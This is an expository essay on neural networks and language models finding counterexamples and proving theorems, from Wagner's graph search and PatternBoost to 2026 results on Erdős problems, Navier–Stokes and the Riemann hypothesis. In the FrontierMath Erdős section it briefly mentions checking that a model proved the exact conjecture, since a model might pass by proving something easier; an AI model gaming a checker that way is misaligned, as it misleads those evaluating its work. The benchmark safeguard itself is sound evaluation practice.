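The matching number μ of a graph is the largest number of edges one can pick without any two sharing a vertex. A number λ is an eigenvalue of the graph if one can assign numbers to the vertices, not all zero, so that the numbers on each vertex's neighbors add up to λ times the vertex's own number. The largest eigenvalue is λ₁.

Wagner chose graphs with 19 vertices, which have 171 possible edges. His program uses a technique called the deep cross-entropy method:

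1. Give the network random parameters.
2. Go through the 171 possible edges in a fixed order. For each one, feed the network the decisions so far and a marker for the current edge. The network outputs a probability, and the program includes the edge with that probability.
3. Build many graphs in this way and calculate λ₁ + μ for each.
4. Keep the small percentage of graphs with the lowest totals.
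5. Adjust the parameters slightly, so that the decisions that produced those graphs become more likely.
6. Carry the very best graphs over to the next round and return to step 2.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the method as essentially an evolutionary algorithm. The network never receives the conjecture or any facts about graphs, and its only feedback is the score of each finished graph.

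After about 5,000 rounds, which took a few hours on an ordinary PC, the total fell below the conjectured minimum. The resulting graph has two hubs, each joined to eight outer vertices of its own, and one middle vertex joined to both hubs. It is simple enough to check by hand. If each outer vertex is labelled 1, each hub √10 and the middle vertex 2, the labels around a hub add up to 8 + 2 = 10, which is √10 times the hub's own label. The same rule holds at the other vertices. Since all the labels are positive, √10 is the largest eigenvalue by a standard theorem. Every edge touches a hub, so μ = 2. The total is therefore √10 + 2 ≈ 5.16, while the conjectured minimum is √18 + 1 ≈ 5.24.

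The network has 342 inputs (171 for the decisions and 171 for the marker), three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 4 neurons, and one output. Including biases, that makes

343 × 128 + 129 × 64 + 65 × 4 + 5 = 52,425 parameters.

A human brain has about two billion synapses for each of them.

Wagner learned afterwards that Dragan Stevanović had already disproved this conjecture with a graph of 600 vertices, so Wagner's smaller graph was new but did not settle an open question. *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023) names two random search methods as the state of the art for refuting conjectures about graphs. Neither method needs a neural network.

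Wagner's result on a question from Richard Brualdi and Lei Cao is better evidence. The permanent of a square grid of zeros and ones is the number of ways to pick ones so that each row and each column contains exactly one pick. Brualdi and Cao asked how large the permanent can be if the grid avoids one arrangement: a one on the right, then a one on the left in a lower row, then a one between them in a still lower row. They guessed at the best design, which has a permanent of 143 for a 10 × 10 grid. Wagner found a 10 × 10 grid that also avoids the arrangement and has a permanent above 394, which anyone can check by computing it. He reports that the network worked well by itself up to about this size but needed other methods for larger grids. It had about 34,000 parameters if it received grids in the same form as graphs.

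Some of Wagner's other counterexamples needed more help from him. For one conjecture about distances in graphs, a counterexample had to make a certain quantity zero or negative, and the network's best graph with 30 vertices only reached about 0.4. But all the best graphs had the same shape, a long path with a star near the middle. Wagner stopped the run, varied this design himself and found a counterexample with 203 vertices. He acknowledges that he didn't refute any of the most famous conjectures in the field.

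### Adding a transformer to a simple search

Wagner's kind of network becomes hard to train when an object takes more than a few hundred decisions to describe. *PatternBoost* (Charton, Ellenberg, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) uses a small transformer instead. First, a simple search makes many objects by small random changes, and a scoring rule picks out the best. The transformer then trains on these and produces similar ones. These new objects often contain mistakes, so the search repairs and improves them before the next round.

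The best-known result concerns a six-dimensional cube, which has 64 corners and 192 edges. Any two corners are at most six edges apart, and the problem is to delete as many edges as possible while keeping this true. About 30 years earlier, mathematicians had conjectured that at least 82 edges must remain, but PatternBoost found a way to keep only 81. To verify this, a program only has to check the distances between 2,016 pairs of corners.

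The study's standard transformers have two to six layers and represent each token with 16 to 128 numbers. A layer that uses d numbers per token has about 12d² parameters, so these networks have about 6,000 to 1.2 million parameters, plus some for their token tables. A fruit fly's brain has about 50 million synapses.

Charton and colleagues tested how much each part of the method contributes on the problem of finding the largest number of edges in a triangle-free graph with 20 vertices, which is known to be 100. The simple search reached 99 twice in 40,000 attempts and never reached 100. They then trained a two-layer transformer on the best quarter of these graphs and ran the search again from 37,000 of its outputs, reaching 100 edges 46 times. With the transformer alone, the best graph after fifty rounds had only 48 edges. The two parts worked much better together on this problem, but the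 study gives no such comparison for the cube, so the simple search might have found the 81 edges by itself.

PatternBoost doesn't always beat a search designed for a single problem. On Brualdi and Cao's question with 25 × 25 grids, a simple search reached a permanent of 641,000 and PatternBoost reached 5,101,230. The researchers then spent two weeks on a specialised search without machine learning, which reached 5,200,384.

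Other researchers have since applied PatternBoost to new problems. *An AI enhanced approach to the tree unimodality conjecture* (2025) used it on an old conjecture about trees, which are connected graphs without cycles. *Trees and Graphs with Non Log-concave Dominating Set Sequence via AI Tools* (2026) concerns dominating sets, which are sets of vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour in the set. The numbers of dominating sets of each size might be expected to be log-concave, meaning that the square of each number is at least the product of the numbers before and after it. The researchers used PatternBoost to look for graphs and trees that break this rule. Their strongest theorem, that a tree can break the rule in as many places as one likes, came from a construction they made without PatternBoost, by modifying an earlier one.

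*Towards Learning-Guided Discovery of Extremal Geometric Constructions* (2026) explains that, in principle, applying the method to a new problem means changing only the scoring rule, but that problems about points and shapes required further adaptations.

### Training on problems made from their answers

A network usually learns from solved examples, which are scarce when the problem is open. Two groups created their own examples by inventing solutions and then constructing problems to fit them.

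Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, applied this idea to stability. Suppose some equations describe how several quantities change over time, and the system is at rest when all of them are zero. If it starts close to rest, will it stay close? In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that it will if one can find a function V that works like the height of a bowl. V must be zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else, grow without limit far away, and never increase as the system moves. For the equations

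dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −y

the function V = x² + y² works, because it changes at the rate −2x² − 2y², which is never positive. Nobody knows a general method for finding V, or for telling whether one exists.

Starting from V is much easier. The researchers generated a random V and then wrote equations of motion under which V never increases. They simplified the equations so that V couldn't simply be copied from them. They trained a transformer on about a million such pairs, with the equations as input and a formula for V as output. The transformer has eight layers of width 640, which comes to about 90 million parameters if the half that reads the equations and the half that writes the formula have eight layers each.

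The researchers then generated random systems of equations and discarded those that an easy test showed to be unstable. The transformer could make up to 50 guesses for each system, and separate software checked them. It found a valid V for 10.1% of systems of two to five polynomial equations, compared with 2.1% for the best existing tool. On other kinds of equation, the rates were 12.7% and 3.5%. These percentages are low partly because many of the systems are probably unstable, in which case no V exists. Adding 1,000 of the network's own verified answers to its training data raised its success rate on a fresh set of polynomial systems from 9.6% to 11.9%.

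Most of these functions are new only because nobody had asked about those particular random equations. The general problem remains open. The evidence is weaker for the non-polynomial systems, since one checker tested V numerically and the other proved the conditions only within a chosen distance of the rest point. The comparison with people is not very informative. On easier problems that existing software could solve, the network scored 84% and 25 master's students scored 9%, but each student had only half an hour for three problems.

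In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) studied how few multiplications of single numbers are needed to multiply two matrices, or grids of numbers, a question mathematicians had worked on for decades. The usual method takes eight multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method also works on 4 × 4 matrices if each is treated as a 2 × 2 grid of smaller matrices. Using it twice this way takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

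The researchers, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, turned the search for better methods into a game. The starting position is a three-dimensional array of numbers that records which products contribute to which entry of the answer. Each move subtracts a simple array that corresponds to one multiplication. If the array contains only zeros after 47 moves, those moves are a correct method with 47 multiplications, so finishing the game proves the result. The system, AlphaTensor, loses a point for every move. It usually has more than 10¹² possible moves to choose from, so a network proposes promising ones and estimates how many more moves are needed, while a search looks ahead. To make practice puzzles with known solutions, the researchers added up random simple arrays.

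AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices using 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. Some of its other records have been beaten. Its method for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 used 96 multiplications, and within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced this to 95 by transforming that method, without a neural network. The record of 47 appears to stand, but the method doesn't work in ordinary arithmetic. In 2025, DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve, which uses large language models, found a method with 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers.

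The article's main text describes AlphaTensor's network but doesn't give its parameter count. DeepMind's largest published language model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters, and AlphaTensor's specialised game-playing network was probably far smaller.

### Patterns that led people to a theorem

A network can also contribute to a theorem without producing any part of the proof. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, studied knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Some of the numbers that help to tell knots apart come from algebra, including a whole number called the signature. Others, such as a volume, come from the geometry of the space around the knot. The mathematicians on the team suspected an undiscovered link between the two kinds.

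They trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric measurements. It had three hidden layers of 300 neurons, with 180,600 parameters between them, and perhaps 10,000 more at its input and output. It was right for 78% of knots it hadn't trained on, compared with a baseline of 25%, so the signature was very probably linked to the measurements. The researchers then calculated how sensitive the network's error was to each measurement. Three stood out, and a network that received only those three did just as well.

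People did the rest. They combined the three measurements into a new quantity, which they named the natural slope, and saw that it was usually close to twice the signature. With the slope as its only input, a simple linear formula also predicted the signature with 78% accuracy. Their first conjecture about how far apart the two quantities can be was false, as they showed by constructing special knots. They then proved a corrected version. For some constant c, every knot K of the kind they studied satisfies

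|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

where σ is the signature, vol the volume and inj another geometric measurement, the injectivity radius.

This result comes closer than any other in this section to a theorem that mathematicians value for what it explains. Davies and colleagues call it one of the first connections between the algebra and the geometry of knots. The network showed that a pattern existed and which measurements mattered. But it could output only signatures, so it could not state or prove the theorem.

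The team used a different network on Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which belong to the study of symmetry. A 40-year-old conjecture held that one can compute these polynomials from unlabelled versions of certain diagrams. By examining which parts of a diagram most affected the network's predictions, the researchers found a new way to divide up the diagrams, and they proved a formula based on this division. They also proposed a more general formula that would settle the conjecture, and found that it held for about three million examples. *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since resolved the conjecture.

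PatternMiner automates much of what people did in the work on knots. A language-model agent generates data, trains small models, examines them for patterns, proposes conjectures, looks for counterexamples and attempts proofs. Zeng and colleagues gave it five broad problems from a well-known survey by Richard Stanley, and it produced new results on four. On one problem, the agent kept looking for individual examples, each harder than the last, until the researchers told it to look for a construction that worked at every size, which led to a theorem.

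The small models in PatternMiner find patterns, but a large language model turns those patterns into theorems, so PatternMiner's successes aren't evidence of what small networks can do alone. The patterns also vary in quality. In one test, features extracted from a small transformer predicted no better than random combinations of its internal numbers.

### Sizes and results

FunSearch belongs here for its method, although its network isn't small. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which uses a language model to write short programs. An evaluator runs them, and the best go back to the model as examples to improve on. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, three points wide in each direction, with no three in a line, counting lines that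 wrap around the grid's edges. FunSearch found 512 points, and the previous record was 496. Google hasn't published the language model's size.

| Work | Parameters | New result | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner, 19-vertex graph | 52,425 | Smaller counterexample to a conjecture already refuted | Random searches without a network now do better on such problems |
| Wagner, 10 × 10 grid | About 34,000 | Disproof of Brualdi and Cao's guess | PatternBoost and a specialised search went on to larger grids |
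| Davies and colleagues, knots | About 190,000 | Pattern that led people to a theorem | PatternMiner automates much of the procedure |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Not in the main text | 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2 with 47 multiplications | Apparently still the record, though others beat the 5 × 5 result |
| Romera-Paredes and colleagues | Unpublished | 512 points with no three in a line | Apparently still the record |
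| Charton and colleagues | About 6,000 to 1.2 million | Disproof of the conjecture about the cube | Others have applied the method to trees and geometry |
| Alfarano and colleagues | About 90 million | Stability proofs for random polynomial systems | Training on its own answers improved it |

### Crediting the network, the search or the people

None of these networks worked alone, which is an obvious objection to crediting them with the results. People chose the question, decided how to write the objects as strings of symbols, and supplied the program that scored the results. If the credit belongs to the whole system of people, programs and networks, that system is larger than a human brain because it includes several.

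Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, makes a version of this objection. He observes that such systems search a narrow space that people fixed in advance, and that a program checks every candidate automatically. The network prunes the search. Liu accepts that this is a form of intuition and that it makes some searches feasible that brute force could never finish. But he thinks these systems still have something in common with brute force, and that the line between clever search and genuine intelligence is debatable.

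Crediting the search instead of the network doesn't support the size argument. If random search finds Wagner's 19-vertex graph without a network, the discovery needed no learned parameters. Even together, the search program and the network are tiny compared with a brain. The objection therefore has to be that people did the part of the work that needed a brain.

This argument is more convincing in some cases than in others. It is right about the knot theorem, because people formed the hypothesis, invented the slope, repaired the conjecture and wrote the proof. PatternBoost also had considerable human help on some problems. For one problem about families of sets, the scoring rule used a structure that other mathematicians had worked out. Another problem asks for as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. The researchers first ran specialised searches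 for about three months and reached 108 points. The transformer learned from those results and reached 110 within days.

In the cube problem, by contrast, the scoring rule only counts edges and the search adds and removes them at random, so neither indicates how to get below 82. The people who posed the question believed 82 was the minimum. The program's list of 81 edges is the whole disproof, apart from a routine check, so the idea that made the proof work came from the program.

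Researchers also choose problems that suit their tools. All the counterexamples in this section are finite objects that a computer can score quickly, and failed attempts are less likely to be published. These successes therefore don't show how often a small network would succeed on a typical open problem, but one success is enough to disprove a claim that such networks can never solve one.

If "original" research means answering a question that mathematicians had posed but failed to settle, the strongest version of the size argument is false. Networks smaller than a fly's brain answered two such questions, Brualdi and Cao's guess and the conjecture about the cube. The fourth premise, that original research needs a capacity close to the brain's, is therefore also false as a general rule. Its defenders could restrict it to research that requires new concepts or a long theoretical argument.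 None of the small networks did that kind of research, so these cases don't refute the narrower claim.

These results also don't refute the more cautious claim that current networks can't do original mathematics unaided. People set up all of these searches, and a network that can only output edges can't choose its own problem or explain why the answer matters.

PatternBoost gives some support to the mildest version of the argument, that small size explains part of the networks' weakness. In a problem about graphs with 33 vertices and no loops of four edges, the best of the smallest transformers needed 8.6 million local searches to reach 91 edges. One with several hundred times as many parameters needed fewer than a million. But other factors mattered too. Marking the end of each row in the text that described a graph cut the share of unusable outputs from about a third to between 5% and 10%.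 Among 20 transformers of the same size that differed only in their random starting values and random choices, two learned more than twice as fast as the rest.

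## Open problems solved by large language models since 2025

In February 2025 Cole Wyeth, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI, wrote on LessWrong that language models had proved no theorem that anyone cares about. His claim was fair at the time. FunSearch had already found its 512 points, but most people would call that a better record rather than a theorem they cared about. By the end of 2026, general language models, which can write out a whole argument instead of a list of edges, had proved theorems that people cared about.

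### AlphaEvolve and a false start

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the system that found a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. It works like FunSearch but handles much longer programs. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about three quarters of them and found a better one on about a fifth.

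AlphaEvolve improved a bound on a kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, six coins fit around a seventh, and in three dimensions, twelve balls fit around a thirteenth. In 11 dimensions, the record was 592 balls, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, which a program can check from the list of coordinates. This only raised the lower bound by one, since nobody knows the true maximum, and people had again supplied the scoring program.

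In a useful literature search, GPT-5 found papers that had already solved ten mathematical problems listed as open. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed these and many hundreds of others, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website. Bloom marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved the ten problems itself and made progress on eleven more. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post.

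Models then started to solve Erdős problems that really were open. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) say in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of these were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. By the grades used earlier, these theorems answered questions that someone had posed, but few people valued them.

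The First Proof project tried to rule out literature searches by using problems from mathematicians who had solved them in their own research but never published the proofs. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempts at all ten first-round problems with an internal model. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and had thirty referees read the 39 resulting proofs. Proofs for seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The models therefore weren't just copying, but a person had already solved each problem with a short proof.

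### The summer of 2026

Mathematicians' opinions changed when an OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture in discrete geometry, a result OpenAI announced in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős found arrangements that do slightly better, and conjectured 80 years ago that none does much better. He expected the number of pairs to stay below n¹·⁰¹, or n to any other fixed power above 1, when n is large.

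OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access to the result. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, called it a milestone. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first autonomous AI result that excited him in itself, not just as a sign of things to come. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, Jacob Tsimerman had tried and failed to disprove the conjecture. Bloom counts the conjecture among three Erdős problems solved by AI that were famous in their fields and the subject of many earlier papers.

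Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said he had found it with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps that send each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Computer algebra can easily check a counterexample by computing the determinant and confirming that two different points land in the same place.

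On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an early version of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Each result settles or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem.

### Sixty-eight problems and a fixed budget

Announcements like these leave out how often the models failed, so Epoch AI and Bloom set up a controlled test. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his site. He picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

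Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had mathematical software and a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access or hints. A separate program then checked that the model had proved exactly the conjecture Bloom had approved, without extra assumptions, since a model might otherwise pass by proving something easier.

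A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but that solution exceeded the spending limit. Epoch had metered the run at a cheaper model's rates because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices. When Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs, the solution came to $405.

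They also gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied settings, and it solved five of the conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all sums of members of a set of n whole numbers differ, its largest member is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | A graph can need infinitely many colours even if it is as close as one likes to needing two | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
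| 126 | The sums of pairs from n numbers involve far more than log n different primes | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth rate for some forbidden two-colourable graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is the oldest. Erdős dated it to 1931, when he was 18, and called it perhaps his first serious problem. The 16 subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} all have different sums, counting the empty set's sum as 0. So do the subsets of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős believed that the largest member of such a set of n numbers could not fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For large sets, mathematicians had got it down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved Erdős wrong by showing that the fraction can be made arbitrarily small when n is large enough.

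Adamczewski and Bloom provisionally judge that Astra's four successful attempts at problem 126 contain three different proofs. The strongest shows that the number of primes grows at least as fast as √n, much faster than Erdős had asked for. A model that had memorised a proof from an overlooked paper would be unlikely to produce three different ones.

Requiring proofs in Lean makes the test stricter than ordinary mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit-distance disproof as an example. The written proof is 18 pages long, and a later Lean version is 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model could find a correct argument of this kind and still run out of money before finishing the code.

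### How the proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture works

Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture, and its proof is short enough to follow. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós asked how many edges a graph needs before it must contain every tree of a given size. The only trees with four vertices are a path and a star with three arms. A graph of separate triangles has as many edges as vertices but contains neither tree, because each piece has only three vertices. According to the conjecture, any graph with more edges than vertices contains both. In general, a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges should contain every tree with k vertices, if n is at least k. Since each edge joins two vertices, this condition means that a vertex has more than k − 2 neighbours on average.

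Mathematicians can easily prove this for graphs with twice as many edges, and they had proved the full conjecture for many special kinds of tree. In the early 1990s four specialists announced a proof for all large trees but did not publish it in full at the time.

Astra's proof uses a count over all possible orderings of the graph's vertices, which is easier to follow as an average. One vertex of the tree is chosen as its root, and the graph's vertices are put in random order, with v as the first. A neighbour of v is called early if the vertices up to and including that neighbour do not contain a copy of the tree with its root at v. The key claim is that the average number of early neighbours, over all orderings, is at most k − 2.

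If the graph contains no copy of the tree, every neighbour is early, so a vertex has at most k − 2 neighbours on average. A graph with a higher average must therefore contain the tree, which proves the conjecture.

In their summary, Adamczewski and Bloom say only that the key claim follows by induction, working up from smaller trees to larger ones. One way to do this, which may differ from Astra's in its details, starts with a single-edge tree. The first neighbour of v completes this tree, so there are 0 early neighbours, which equals k − 2 for k = 2. Two operations then build every other tree.

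1. **Add a new root above the old one.** Suppose the claim holds for a tree with k − 1 vertices, and attach a new root to its old root. Take any neighbour w of v and reverse the shuffle from v to w, so that w comes first and v takes w's place. If the smaller tree, rooted at w, is already complete before v turns up, then v completes the larger one. So w can be early only if v, in the reversed shuffle, is early for the smaller tree or is the vertex that completes it. The first happens at most k − 3 times per shuffle on average, and the second at most once. The total is at most k − 2.
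2. **Join two trees at their roots.** If they have a and b vertices, the combined tree has k = a + b − 1. Turn over vertices until the first tree appears. On average there are at most a − 2 early neighbours before that, and one more may complete the tree. If the later vertices, together with v, contained the second tree, the combined tree would be complete. The remaining early neighbours are therefore also early for the second tree, in a new shuffle that moves the used vertices to the end in reverse order. Different shuffles always give different new ones, so the average for these is at most b − 2. The total is (a − 2) + 1 + (b − 2) = k − 2.

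None of the tools is new. Induction on trees is routine, and averaging over random orderings has been a textbook method since at least 1966, when David Lubell used it in a famously short proof of a theorem about families of sets. The new idea was to ask how many neighbours appear before the tree does, which nobody had published in the 64 years since Erdős and Sós posed the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even famous problems may be solved by a small change to known methods that everybody missed, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged old ones.

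This one looks to me like an elegant combination of familiar steps.

It used very little knowledge, so a large memory can't have been what people lacked. By contrast, Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five, and he expects that working out how it relates to the existing research will take some time.

### Navier–Stokes and the proofs nobody has absorbed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether, under these equations, a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, of which mathematicians had solved only one. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that such a blowup can happen.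 The proof applies to a fluid pushed by an outside force, which Clay's rules allow.

After hearing rumours that two of the Millennium problems had been solved, OpenAI set its newest model to work on all the open ones. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 agents (copies of the model working independently and exchanging messages) and cost millions of dollars. The agents had a proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to translate it into Lean. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Willison (2026), the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. At 100 tokens a second, one copy would have needed 41 years to write that many.

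Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also spent almost a year on related equations, with a lot of help from Claude and from OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Buckmaster says that OpenAI's approach was similar to theirs and that OpenAI began after hearing about their work. He asked whether the model had learned from the drafts they kept in Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before it was public. Even if that is right, a rumour that a problem is nearly solved is valuable because it helps a company decide which problems to spend money on.

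Mathematicians believe the result but have learned little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said it could help the field after serious rewriting. In October Anders Hansen and two colleagues showed that the Lean proof and the manuscript don't contain the same argument, so the computer check doesn't establish that the written proof is right. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

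In early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* puts the number of results in them at 706, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, puts it at 377, most of them from a single prompt. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In mid-November Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, noted that nobody had yet run the standard tests on many of them.

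On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results. It published the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of a standard assumption about how fast algorithms can be. The third was half of another Millennium problem, a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces, is mathematically sound. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page text secret and gave it to a committee of five physicists. In November they confirmed that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but said they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* says the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have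 completed the proof by the 1990s. He sees no similar groundwork for the other half of the problem and expects it to take much longer.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and said he had discovered it with Claude. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. If they do, the formula that predicts how many primes there are below a given number has the smallest possible error.

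Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. That is too much code to read, but other people can check the proof by confirming that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code runs, that it proves that statement, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. Checking the statement was easy because Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already had one. Within a day, volunteers had run the proof through several independently written checkers. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib then certified it, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in it.

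Few people had expected this so soon. The prominent mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In March he had said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. It is unknown whether this proof contains either. On a first look, Tao found that it draws on large parts of modern number theory.

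The proof is also weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, by his own account, Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. His exchanges with Claude would help to show whether the choice of approach was the decisive idea or one of many.

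On the same day Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed a blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations without any outside force. They left out a data file that readers need for one step, so nobody else could fully check the proof. The evidence for the main results differs a good deal:

| Result | Computer check | Written proof |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance disproof | Later Lean version | 18 pages, with published reactions from mathematicians |
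| Five problems from *FrontierMath Erdős* | Lean, with a separate check of each statement | Informal outlines by Bloom |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Lean | 166 pages, with a different argument from the Lean proof |
| Yang–Mills existence | Lean, with a committee's check of the statement | Unreleased in November |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean, with several independent checkers | None |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Lean for many, often without independent tests | Public, with possible errors |
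| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | None by late November | 79 pages, with a data file missing |

A Lean proof is the strongest evidence available that a theorem is true, but it doesn't show why. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires a solution to appear in a suitable publication, wait two years and win general acceptance before it considers paying. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that these rules date from before AI. By early December, the institute hadn't decided what to do about Alpöge's proof.

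### The cost of the failures

Tao has complained that companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call this a numerator without a denominator. OpenAI's ten results from August are an example. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. Willison, in a post about the results, pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. If it had tried a thousand, the ten solutions would look less impressive and much more expensive.

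Success is uncommon where researchers have reported how many problems they tried. A team at Google DeepMind ran a proof-finding agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. In the official run of *FrontierMath Erdős*, Astra solved 3% of the conjectures, at an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution. Including extra attempts, Epoch spent more than $220,000 on five solutions, or more than $44,000 each. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining conjectures, produced no solutions. In the Navier–Stokes effort, the agents wrote 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. Some of that other work may have succeeded, since OpenAI dates its first Yang–Mills proof to the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

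Low success rates matter to anyone who wants to rely on these models, but less to the argument about size, because mathematicians also fail at most of the famous problems they try. Astra's solutions answer the objection about human help better than the small networks' solutions did. Bloom chose the questions and Epoch built the checker, but nobody steered the search, the checker's only feedback was whether a proof was valid, and the idea of counting early neighbours came from the model.

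Choosing the question is still a large part of research. Litt says that in his own work, discovering the right statements is often much harder than proving them. *FrontierMath Erdős* doesn't test this ability, and people or companies also chose the problems behind the other famous results. A defender of the size argument could still make the weaker claim that networks smaller than the brain can solve good problems but can't come up with them.

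### Models of unknown size

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of these models, which limits what their results can show about whether small networks can produce new theorems. The main estimates of GPT-5.5's parameter count are well below the number of synapses in the brain, but GPT-5.5 solved none of Bloom's conjectures. Astra, the unreleased models and the version of Claude that Alpöge used may well be larger.

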